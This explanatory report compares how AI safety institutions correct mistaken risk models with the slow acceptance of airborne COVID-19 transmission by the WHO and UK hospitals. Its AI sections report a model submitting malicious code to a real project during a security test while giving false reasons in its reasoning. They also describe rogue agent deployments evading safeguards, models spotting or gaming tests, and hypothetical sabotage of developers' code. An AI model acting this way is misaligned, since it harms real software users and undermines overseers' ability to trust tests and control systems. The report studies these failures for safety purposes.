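# How AI safety institutions revise a mistaken model of risk, with lessons from the dispute over airborne COVID-19

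## What a risk model is, and what it means for an institution to revise one

A risk model is an account of what causes a harm and by what steps. AI companies, outside testers and governments use risk models to choose which tests to run on an AI system and which precautions to take. A safety institution is any body that uses risk models to judge or limit AI risk. AI systems are new, and even their makers understand their inner workings poorly, so some of the risk models in use will turn out to be wrong.

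A dangerous system can pass a safety test designed around the wrong cause of failure. If a safety team believes that an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, would attack real people's computers only if it mistook them for part of an exercise, the team might test the model by describing various situations and asking whether an attack would hurt anyone. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated replications of the AISI test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so it could have passed a test based on such questions.

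In an older example from medicine, health authorities were slow to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air, and they based much of their early advice on the view that it spreads mainly by large droplets and by touch. This report uses that well-documented episode to test ideas about how institutions correct themselves. Viruses and AI systems differ in ways that may make the comparison fail, and a later section examines its limits.

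### The parts of a risk model

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as the combination of scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm. Risk estimation judges how likely the scenario is and how bad its outcome would be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no definition is universally accepted. Many AI companies use the term "threat modelling", which properly covers only scenarios in which an adversary intends harm.

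One example is a chatbot that helps a novice make a biological weapon. The cause is the chatbot's knowledge, used by someone who means harm. The steps might be that the person asks for help, gets past the chatbot's refusals, receives correct instructions, obtains materials, succeeds in the laboratory and releases the weapon. The harm is the deaths that follow. Each step suggests a precaution, such as a filter on the chatbot's answers or checks by the firms that sell the materials. Each step also suggests a test, such as measuring how often the refusals fail, or whether novices with the chatbot get further in laboratory tasks than novices without it.

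Estimation puts numbers, or at least rough grades, on the steps. As an invented example, if 1,000 people a year try, one in ten gets past the refusals, and one in a hundred of those succeeds in the laboratory, the risk model predicts 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 weapon a year. A better filter that lets through one person in a hundred cuts the figure to 0.1. But the people who defeat a filter may also be unusually capable in a laboratory. If one in ten of them succeeds there, the original figure should have been 10, and taking the laboratory rate from tests on ordinary novices would have made it ten times too low. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. They also object to treating an AI model's score on a capability test as a measure of risk. A high score on a biology exam describes the hazard, but not who would use the knowledge or whether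 they would succeed.

New evidence can change a number in a risk model, or it can call for another scenario. If refusals turn out to fail twice as often as everyone thought, a number changes but the steps leading to harm stay the same. The model needs another scenario when evidence shows that the harm can happen without an ill-intentioned user. The test suite *PropensityBench* (2025) treats the AI agent itself as the possible source of harm. It gives the agent simulated dangerous tools, puts it under pressure to finish a task, and counts how often it crosses a safety boundary. A filter that screens users' requests for bad intent would do little here, because the user may have asked for something harmless.

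METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, built another risk model of this kind for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The feared event was a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running inside an AI company without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence under means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

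### Evaluations, frameworks and chains of thought

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are fixed sets of tasks. In others, known as red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model and adapt as they go. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. It adds that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to their behaviour outside it.

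A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or behaviours trigger which precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median 18%. The criteria were deliberately demanding, and the scores reflect only what companies had written down. No company scored above 10% on committing to update its risk models with findings from red-teaming.

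A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Evaluators read it for signs of what the model is trying to do, though it may not reflect what causes the model's behaviour. In the replications by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons.

### Who judges AI risk, and what they can see

Developers' safety teams see the most evidence. They can question unreleased models, read raw chains of thought and search the logs of internal use. Their employers decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, although Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave it unclear who has the final say over drastic steps such as a pause. Developers also write most of the risk models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims to argue that the risk from misalignment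 (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) is low. The seventh is that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient.

Outside evaluators see what a developer agrees to show them. Donations fund METR, but the companies it assesses provide the access it needs, on terms that have changed from one engagement to the next:

- For the rogue-deployment assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. Any of them could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its information.
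- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked for METR from the company's internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, and in the event redacted nothing.
- In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team "employee-like access". It wrote in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands.

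An evaluator's wider access does not extend to the public. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers.

Timing also limits what outside testers can see. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, so they could not see problems that arose during training or while the company was using the model internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's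 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organisation's task as finding out how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating on the task), which checks the evaluations and only indirectly the model. None of these evaluators decides whether a model is released, so their influence comes from what they conclude and what they may publish.

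Government institutes run their own tests. AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It controls its test environments and publishes its findings, but it is not a regulator.

Regulators have legal force but usually see less of the detail. Stelling and colleagues describe two regimes that rely on developers' own frameworks. Under the code of practice attached to the EU's AI Act, signatories give the EU AI Office their frameworks, which must meet set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company could therefore comply fully even if its framework names the wrong cause of harm.

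### Four levels of revision

"The institution changed its mind" can mean at least four things. Its staff may believe something new. It may say something new in public. It may rewrite its rules, such as the thresholds in a safety framework. Or it may change how people train, test, monitor and release models in practice. Often some of these change while others don't.

| Level | Where it shows | An example of change |
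|---|---|---|
| Belief | Private reports, internal discussion | A private estimate less certain than the published one |
| Statement | Public reports, announcements | An amended risk report |
| Rules | Safety frameworks, laws | A new capability threshold |
| Practice | Training, testing, monitoring, release | Tighter isolation of test environments |

What an institution says publicly can differ from what it believes. In August 2026, Anthropic's public report described a large speed-up of the company's research from AI, but less than a twofold one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement was defensible, but it left out this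 doubt. Evaluators hold things back too. METR has acknowledged that in its early 2026 assessment it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim about a company when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good working relationships affected its judgment calls.

Outside criticism can lead an institution to revise a published statement. After reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected the company to amend the public text. Such an amendment corrects an argument but does not by itself require anyone to act differently.

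An institution can change its rules without revealing its reasons. Anthropic's August report openly lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons as changes since its previous report. But Stelling and colleagues found other frameworks whose commitments had weakened without clear justification. The developer xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. An outsider cannot tell from this whether xAI had decided the danger was smaller or had found the thresholds inconvenient.

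An institution sometimes changes its practice before it changes its beliefs about a risk. After the July 2026 incident, AISI strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its test environments while it was still investigating the model's behaviour. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. These precautions are sound under several rival explanations of the model's behaviour, so AISI did not have to settle on one before adopting them.

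Companies can also fail to do what they promised. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually describes a model's testing, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo Research may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomed the pilot but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

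The most important gap for safety is between what an institution believes and what it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several ways an evaluation can fail, including when its results are accurate but other priorities override them. In that case, nobody has a mistaken risk model, and better evidence would not help.

### Errors in two directions

A risk model can understate a danger or overstate it. In the chatbot example, a team understates the danger if it assumes that novices always fail in the laboratory when step-by-step coaching gets some of them through. It overstates the danger if it treats a high exam score as proof of a threat when nearly everyone would still fail for lack of practical skill. Understating a danger can allow the harm to happen, while overstating it has less visible effects, such as refusals to legitimate researchers and staff time that could have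 gone to a more serious problem.

Bengio and colleagues write that governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Several developers faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They therefore released the models with additional safeguards, choosing to risk overstating a danger that had not been demonstrated.

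One mistaken model can make an institution too cautious in some areas and too lax in others. A team convinced that all danger comes from malicious users may block harmless biology questions and also give its own agents too much freedom on the company's computers. An institution can also be right about the overall danger and wrong about a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

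It is often hard to know at the time which way a risk model errs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, but outsiders struggle to tell whether a good score means that a model is safe or that training simply taught it to game the test.

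## The dispute over airborne transmission of COVID-19

When COVID-19 began to spread in early 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, relied on the droplet model, in which an infected person who coughs, sneezes or speaks gives off large wet drops that fall within a metre or two. Other people catch the virus when a drop lands in their eyes, nose or mouth, or when they touch a contaminated surface and then their face. Scientists who study aerosols said that an infected person also breathes out virus in particles small enough to float, which other people inhale. These particles are densest close to the person, as smoke is close to a smoker, but in a badly ventilated room they build up and can infect someone on the far side.

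Both models predict that most infections happen at close range, which made them hard to tell apart, but they lead to different precautions. Under the droplet model, people should keep their distance, wash their hands, clean surfaces and wear surgical masks, which fit loosely and stop splashes. Under the aerosol model, they also need fresh or filtered air and less time in crowded rooms, and hospital staff near infected patients need respirators, which seal against the face and filter the air the wearer breathes in. British hospitals use a grade of respirator called FFP3, and a trained tester has to check the fit on each wearer.

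If aerosols were an important route of transmission, people who sat two metres apart for hours in a stuffy room were in more danger than they knew. But hospitals would waste scarce respirators by guarding against aerosols that posed little risk. Staff already wore respirators for "aerosol-generating procedures", such as putting a tube into a patient's airway, which were an exception under the droplet model. The dispute in hospitals was about ordinary care, such as a nurse washing a patient who was coughing.

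### The WHO's changing position

At the end of March 2020 the WHO posted on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". *COVID-19 and Airborne Transmission* (Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues, 2023) recounts what followed from the scientists' side. On 1 April Lidia Morawska, an aerosol scientist in Brisbane, sent the WHO a petition from 36 experts in fields from aerosol physics to clinical medicine. Two days later the group joined a video call with WHO staff and advisers. The scientists pointed to outbreaks in restaurants, call centres, cruise ships and a choir, where people had fallen ill well beyond the distance droplets were thought to travel. The advisers wanted direct proof that the air contained plenty of virus.

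Morawska and colleagues felt afterwards that the WHO's side had set out to undermine their case. Mitchell Schwaber, who chairs the WHO's advisory group on infection control, says the group took the issues very seriously, but that the evidence at the time did not call for airborne precautions in hospitals. His account comes from a *Nature* feature, which Medical Brief's *Why did it take 2 years for WHO to admit that COVID is airborne?* condenses. On 16 April the WHO replied in writing that airborne spread was "predominantly opportunistic and mainly limited to aerosol generating procedures".

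The scientists then tried to publish their case, but two journals rejected it before a third, Clinical Infectious Diseases, published it on 6 July 2020 as an open letter supported by 239 scientists. The next day the WHO acknowledged that evidence of airborne spread was emerging, and on 9 July it listed airborne transmission among the possible routes in a scientific brief. Morawska and colleagues complain that the WHO wrote about droplets in the brief with much more certainty than about aerosols. The brief also defined airborne transmission as spread over long distances and times, which excluded inhaling the virus during a conversation.

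More changes followed:

- On 20 October 2020 the WHO accepted that aerosols can transmit the virus, but only as a concern in crowded and poorly ventilated indoor spaces.
- On 1 March 2021 it published a "roadmap" for better indoor ventilation. Morawska's group had helped to review it, but regretted that the WHO did not directly connect ventilation with airborne transmission.
- At the end of April 2021 it added long-range aerosol transmission to its web page on how the virus spreads.
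- On 23 December 2021 it put the word "airborne" on that page, for inhalation both close to an infected person and across a room.

In April 2024 the WHO published a report on terminology, to which the UK Health Security Agency contributed. The report proposed the phrase "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of every size, in place of a fixed boundary between droplets and aerosols. Scientific disciplines had been using "airborne" in different senses, which had added to the confusion (UKHSA, 2025). The dispute was therefore partly about terminology, but the WHO's letter of April 2020 was also wrong about a physical process, because it played down the inhalation of virus during ordinary life.

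### Hospital guidance in the UK

British hospitals began with stricter protection and then relaxed it. In January 2020 the public health agencies provisionally classed COVID-19 as an airborne "high consequence infectious disease", a category whose rules require respirators. The government removed it from the category on 19 March. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Lisa Ritchie, who led infection control at NHS England, said the agencies had cited low overall mortality, greater awareness among clinicians and the arrival of a reliable test. The route of transmission is not one of the criteria, so in her view the decision did not mean that anyone had changed their mind about how the virus spread.

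It did end the automatic use of respirators. Under the guidance that followed, staff wore them in intensive care and during aerosol-generating procedures. On general wards, staff wore surgical masks when they came within a metre of a patient. Ritchie wrote that the guidance rested on a reasonable assumption that the virus spread like the one that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, mainly by droplets and contaminated surfaces.

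The UK IPC Cell, a committee of infection-control leads from the four nations' health bodies, took over the guidance, and Ritchie chaired the committee from June 2020 to March 2021. Barry Jones, chair of a campaign group, the Covid-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a modelling group had warned the government's scientific advisers about aerosols as early as 14 April 2020. By December there was disagreement inside the Cell as well. According to minutes quoted in the BBC's *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told*, Colin Brown of Public Health England, UKHSA's predecessor, told a meeting on 22 December that "our understanding of aerosol transmission has changed" and raised a precautionary move to FFP3 respirators.

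The guidance on masks did not change. UKHSA cites the dissent recorded in the Cell's minutes as evidence that the Cell did not suffer from groupthink, which it says would show in views that failed to change with new evidence. The dissent is only weak evidence of this, since the Cell could hear new evidence and still keep its rule. In spring 2021 the Royal College of Nursing was calling for an official review, as The Independent reported in *NHS Covid guidelines 'fundamentally flawed' and need replacing, says nursing union*.

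In November 2021 the Cell removed specific particle sizes from its definitions, partly because ward staff cannot measure them. On 7 January 2022 officials from across the UK met to discuss respirators and agreed that existing guidance already allowed their "appropriate clinical use", according to a statement that Susan Hopkins, UKHSA's chief medical adviser, gave to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. That May UKHSA archived the COVID-specific guidance, and England's hospitals moved to a general manual. Two months later, too late to change the archived guidance, a panel set up in February 2021 to examine the question concluded with high confidence that the evidence supported airborne transmission.

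### Evidence from outbreaks and air samples

The best-known outbreak followed a choir rehearsal in Skagit County, Washington State, on 10 March 2020. Sixty-one people attended the two-and-a-half-hour rehearsal, including one with cold-like symptoms. County health investigators later counted 32 confirmed and 20 probable cases among the other 60, and two people died. One person's droplets could hardly have landed on most of the choir. But the singers had sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs, and the investigators thought close proximity had probably contributed, along with the singing.

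A standard equation for infection in a shared room shows how the aerosol model explains such numbers:

P = 1 − e^(−d)

Here P is the chance of infection and d is the average number of infectious doses each person inhales, which rises with time spent in the room and falls as the supply of fresh air increases. If 52 of 60 people fell ill, P was 0.87 and d was about 2. If ventilation alone removed the virus, doubling it would have halved d to 1, and about 38 people would have fallen ill. Halving the length of the rehearsal as well would have reduced that to about 24. The equation assumes that everyone inhaled the virus from evenly mixed air, so a good fit does not prove that they did. It can still show how much ventilation and time would matter if the aerosol model were right.

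Two teams drew different conclusions from an outbreak in a restaurant. On 24 January 2020 an infected visitor ate lunch in Guangzhou, China, near two other families, and nine more people at the three tables fell ill. Local disease-control researchers concluded that the air conditioner had blown droplets from table to table. They thought aerosols less likely, because no waiters or other diners had caught the virus and swabs from the air conditioner were negative. A team led by Yuguo Li, a building engineer at the University of Hong Kong, later released a tracer gas in the restaurant and simulated the airflow. They found that the three tables shared a pocket of recirculating air and that each diner had received only about one litre of fresh air per second, roughly a tenth of the commonly recommended rate. Neither team could measure the virus in the air the diners had breathed, but both explanations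 required moving air to carry it further than a one-metre rule allowed for.

Unlike the choir and restaurant outbreaks, the bus outbreak had a comparison group. On 19 January 2020, two buses took worshippers to a Buddhist event in Zhejiang province, in eastern China, and one carried an infected passenger. Researchers found that 24 of the 68 people on that bus caught the virus, including the first patient, and none of the 60 on the other bus did. Passengers near the patient were not significantly more likely to fall ill than those further away, which counts against the droplet model. The passengers had also mixed at the event, where seven of 172 other people later tested positive, so some passengers may have caught the virus there rather than on the bus.

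Larger collections of outbreaks also suggested airborne transmission. According to Medical Brief, an analysis of outbreaks up to August 2020 found that people were more than 18 times as likely to catch the virus indoors as outdoors. Aerosols could explain the difference because they disperse outdoors and collect in rooms, while large drops fall at much the same speed in both places. But people also spend longer together indoors, and contact tracers may miss an infection between strangers in a park. The figure also doesn't show whether people inhaled the virus from across a room or at arm's length, because a breeze reduces both risks.

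Air sampling came closest to the direct proof that the WHO's advisers had asked for. In a laboratory experiment published in March 2020, US government scientists found that the virus stayed infectious for at least three hours in an artificial aerosol, though the machine that produced the aerosol did not closely mimic a person breathing. Researchers often found the virus's genetic material in hospital air, but that material can remain after the virus has stopped being infectious. Later that year, a University of Florida team collected live virus two to nearly five metres from patients, in a hospital room where nobody was performing an aerosol-generating procedure, and its genome matched a patient's. The team sampled only that room and could not show that anyone had inhaled enough of the virus to fall ill.

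Each of these findings could have another explanation, such as shared snacks in the choir or mixing at the temple. Trish Greenhalgh, a health researcher at Oxford, argues that a theory has to fit all the data, and that "nothing explains these superspreader events except aerosol spread". Her argument is strong because the droplet model needs a separate explanation for each outbreak, while the aerosol model explains them all in the same way. By late 2020 it was very hard to argue that airborne infection was rare outside special medical procedures. However, the outbreaks were a poor guide to the share of all infections that were airborne, because investigators study a choir with 52 cases but seldom study one person infecting a partner at home.

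### The case for the droplet model

Officials started from related viruses because they had little other evidence. UKHSA points out that SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, were the natural comparison, and that early research from China found that the new virus spread mainly by droplets and contact, with insufficient evidence of airborne spread. Ritchie described the evidence that SARS had spread by aerosol as "weak, circumstantial and very limited in volume". In her view the most convincing example was a Hong Kong apartment complex where contaminated air had apparently travelled through the plumbing, which is weak evidence of spread through breathing and talking.

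Starting there was reasonable, but officials were reasoning by analogy from diseases whose own routes of transmission were uncertain. Li had studied SARS too, and had concluded that it probably spread through the air. The COVID-19 guidance was also adapted from guidance for pandemic influenza, which Ritchie's team had revised in 2019. In that review, her team had found "surprisingly little influenza-specific evidence" on how influenza spreads, and had relied partly on inference from other respiratory viruses.

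The pattern of infection seemed to support them. Most people caught the virus from someone nearby, and UKHSA still infers from spread within two metres that droplets were the likely cause. But inhaled aerosols would produce the same pattern. Morawska and colleagues trace the mistake to doctors' tendency to reserve "airborne" for long distances, which led them to assume that only large droplets could infect people at close range.

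Defenders of the droplet model also argued that if COVID-19 were airborne, it would spread like measles, which everyone accepted as airborne. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Early estimates for COVID-19 were between two and three, close to those for influenza. The comparison counts against the idea that every infected person fills a building with virus, but a disease can spread slowly through the air if most patients give off little virus or if infection takes a large dose. Tuberculosis, for example, is airborne and much less contagious than measles.

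In June 2020 a reviewer for one of the journals that rejected the open letter objected that cases were falling in many countries that had taken no precautions against airborne spread. The reviewer thought this gave "reasonable assurance" that the virus was spreading by contact and perhaps short-range droplets. But many of those countries had recently closed workplaces and restaurants, and spring had drawn people outdoors, so cases would have fallen under either model.

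The officials had a better case on respirators. In a laboratory, an FFP3 respirator filters far more than a surgical mask, but on a ward staff may wear it badly or take it off to eat, and they can also catch the virus at home. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the Inquiry that the evidence for a difference in protection was "extremely weak". An international trial published in 2022 compared surgical masks with N95 respirators, a slightly lower grade than FFP3, among about 1,000 health workers. COVID-19 was caught by 10.5% of those assigned surgical masks and 9.3% of those assigned N95s. The result was compatible with surgical masks being somewhat better than N95s, or with their raising the risk by more than two-thirds. The trial therefore does not demonstrate a benefit from respirators, or give good reason to think that the two protect equally well.

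Respirators also have drawbacks. UKHSA lists skin ulcers, dehydration and muffled speech, which is hardest on patients with dementia or limited English. Putting one on can delay resuscitation. The existing precautions also did some good. Ritchie cites a Public Health England estimate that infection control in the first wave prevented about half of the infections that health workers would otherwise have caught, and about 80% of those among hospital patients. Universal masking was the most useful measure among staff. That supports the precautions more than the droplet model behind them, because a surgical mask also catches some aerosol, especially when the infected person wears it.

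Ritchie and Hopkins both deny that shortages influenced the advice, and Ritchie notes that buying equipment was outside the Cell's remit. Yet her team had warned in its influenza review that respirators might run short in a pandemic and that staff should avoid using them unnecessarily. So scarcity was already a consideration in the work behind the 2020 guidance, whether or not anyone in the Cell thought about stock levels. Rationing respirators would have been defensible, but it would have called for a different explanation to nurses, because a surgical mask can be the best available without being good enough.

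Much of this testimony reflects a disagreement over whether to ask which route of transmission is dominant or which routes are worth blocking. Ritchie told the Inquiry that the scientific literature did not support airborne spread as the "predominant route of transmission". Whitty said it was still uncertain in 2024 whether aerosols were the dominant route. Their critics could accept both statements and still object, because a route that causes a third of infections may be worth blocking even if another causes more. Hopkins said that identifying a dominant route had not stopped others from being considered. But the mask guidance for general wards gave little weight to airborne spread unless a hospital decided otherwise.

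### The Inquiry's findings

Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its *Module 3 Report*, on health care, on 19 March 2026. The *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls the initial guidance "flawed" because it assumed spread by contact and did not take proper account of how far the virus was "also spread by airborne transmission". In her Chair's Statement on the report, Hallett adds that "fundamental flaws" in the approach put patients and health workers at risk. The Inquiry also found that protective equipment was so scarce at the start that staff sometimes worked in unsuitable kit (*We coped, but only just*, 2026).

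Jones's alliance, CATA, reads the report as vindicating its view that the airborne route is dominant. The summary is more cautious, stating that the virus was "also" airborne and that the fault lay in not properly considering the extent of airborne spread. That finding does not require aerosols to be the main route, so it can stand even if Whitty's doubts prove justified.

The four levels of revision described earlier (belief, statement, rules and practice) changed at different speeds in the WHO and in British hospitals.

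| Level | WHO | UK hospital guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Acknowledged emerging evidence in July 2020 | Open disagreement by December 2020; expert panel convinced by July 2022 |
| Statement | "Airborne" on its public page in December 2021 | UKHSA accepts an airborne role but doubts that it dominates |
| Rules | New terms in 2024; hospital guidance still under revision in 2025 | Particle sizes gone in November 2021; wider use of respirators still a local decision |
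| Practice | In the hands of national authorities and hospitals | Too little capacity for fit testing; a large backlog of building maintenance |

Of these, beliefs are the hardest for outsiders to date. The WHO invited Li to join its infection-control advisers after he spoke to them in mid-2020, so some of its staff were probably taking aerosols more seriously than its public advice suggested. In Britain, advisers accepted parts of the aerosol model but not the conclusions their critics drew from it. In one paper, now an exhibit of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, they wrote that face shields were unlikely to protect the wearer against small aerosols, but judged the evidence for aerosol spread too weak to recommend respirators outside high-risk areas.

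By 2026 only rules and practice still lagged. NHS England's *National infection prevention and control manual (NIPCM) for England* sets out principles to support decisions by individual organisations, which assess their own risks. A hospital may therefore give respirators to all its ward staff, and Ritchie stresses that national guidance never prevented this. But hospitals are not required to do so, and responsibility was widely spread. The Cell drafted the guidance, Public Health England published it, employers assessed the risk in their own buildings, and the Health and Safety Executive enforced workplace law. UKHSA acknowledges some early misunderstanding about who "owned" the guidance. Each body could regard the decision on respirators as partly someone else's.

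Equipment and buildings change more slowly than documents. UKHSA says that fit-testing staff for wide use of FFP3 respirators would require capacity and expertise the NHS lacks. It calls ventilation one of the most effective measures against respiratory infection, and notes that the NHS has a £14 billion maintenance backlog. The British Occupational Hygiene Society, a professional body for workplace health, says in *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn* that health workers still lack effective protection. Hallett recommended that future guidance cover every plausible route of transmission until evidence rules it out, and the government responded in September 2026.

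### What remains disputed

Scientists still disagree about what share of infections aerosols cause. Researchers from Harvard and the University of Maryland reviewed the published studies and concluded that most now point to aerosols as the main route for respiratory viruses in general, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 should change how hospitals reduce respiratory virus risk*. UKHSA maintains that the evidence for any dominant route is unclear. The two sides are closer than in 2020, since both now accept that people catch COVID-19 by inhaling the virus and both want better ventilation.

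The harm done by the delay is even more uncertain. The Hazards Campaign (2026), a workplace safety group, says the droplet assumption stayed in official guidance for more than fifteen months and that health workers faced six times the infection risk of the general population. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the guidance, because health workers would have met more infected people whatever protective equipment they wore. Morawska and colleagues believe the delay caused many deaths, but acknowledge that there is "no reliable counterfactual". Dale Fisher, an infectious-diseases physician who chairs the steering committee of a WHO outbreak network, doubts that confusion over the word "airborne" had a defining effect on the pandemic.

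Estimating the effect of the WHO's position in April 2020 would require knowing how many infections happened through the air despite the measures already in place, how many of those infections better ventilation and respirators would have prevented, and how many governments and hospitals would have adopted these remedies if the WHO had spoken differently. Nobody has good figures for any of these. Countries were free to depart from the WHO's advice, and some of the remedies, such as rebuilding a hospital's ventilation, would have taken years.

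At least one of the unknowns could be tested experimentally. Hopkins's statement describes a proposed trial in which some hospitals would give staff FFP3 respirators for all contact with patients, while others would use surgical masks except during aerosol-generating procedures. UKHSA sought funding for a trial comparing the two kinds of mask but did not get it. In its closing statement to the Inquiry, UKHSA still said the evidence that respirators protect better than surgical masks was weak.

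## When evidence contradicts a causal model

A prediction about a particular outbreak or safety test depends on a causal model of the risk and on auxiliary assumptions, which are background claims such as that a test works or that patients remember whom they met. When the prediction fails, the model may be wrong, but so may one of these assumptions. People who favour the model can keep it by blaming an assumption, sometimes correctly.

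### Auxiliary assumptions and anomalies

If a model and some auxiliary assumptions together imply a prediction, and the prediction turns out to be false, it follows only that the model and the assumptions are not all true. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general in 1951. Suppose a safety team thinks that an AI model would never sabotage its developers' work, and the AI model then alters their code in a test. The team might give up its view, or it might decide instead that the instructions were unclear, that the AI model took the test for a game, or that the grading software misclassified a harmless edit as sabotage.

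In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and questioned the assumption that all the planets were known. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915.

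The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a test for such rescues. A good rescue predicts something new that people can check, and at least some of what it predicts comes true, as with Neptune, while a bad one only explains the failure. Lakatos called a line of research "degenerating" when its supporters kept having to make bad rescues. The test can take decades, as it did when astronomers searched for Le Verrier's second planet.

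The proposal that an air conditioner had blown droplets between tables at the Guangzhou restaurant could have been a good rescue of the droplet model, because it predicts that infections at a distance happen mainly where a strong air current runs from the infected person to the others. Blaming shared snacks for the choir outbreak is a weaker rescue because it explains only that outbreak.

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists usually set aside anomalies, observations that their accepted framework does not explain, in the hope that someone will solve them later. They seldom abandon a framework until they have another to replace it. Bettag and Bittner (2026), in *Living Through the Scientific Revolution From Droplet to Aerosol Transmission*, compare the defenders of the droplet model to the astronomers who kept the Earth at the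 centre of the universe by adding circles to the planets' paths. The comparison is a little unfair to the defenders, because Copernicus needed extra circles too, and at the time neither system clearly needed fewer repairs. Kuhn's account also gives an institution no rule for deciding when it has seen enough anomalies, so the institution has to compare what the rival models predict.

### Discriminating evidence

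Discriminating evidence is an observation that is much more likely under one risk model than under its rival. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. If an observation has a probability of 0.6 under one model and 0.1 under the other, the ratio is 6. If it is equally likely under both, the ratio is 1 and the observation gives no reason to prefer either model.

Doctors had observed infection at close range for decades, but it is equally consistent with the droplet and aerosol models. Each study showing it has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a hundred such studies combined still have a ratio of 1, so the evidence for the droplet model was much weaker than it looked.

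Better evidence came from situations in which the two models make different predictions. Bettag and Bittner point to a 2020 study of American football in which players wore devices that recorded how close they came to one another. It found no transmission outdoors. The droplet model predicts infections on the field, where players breathe heavily at close quarters, while the aerosol model predicts few, because open air dilutes the virus. This comparison also assumes that some infectious players took the field. The league was testing players and tracing their contacts, so there may have been very few, and if there were none, both models predict no infections.

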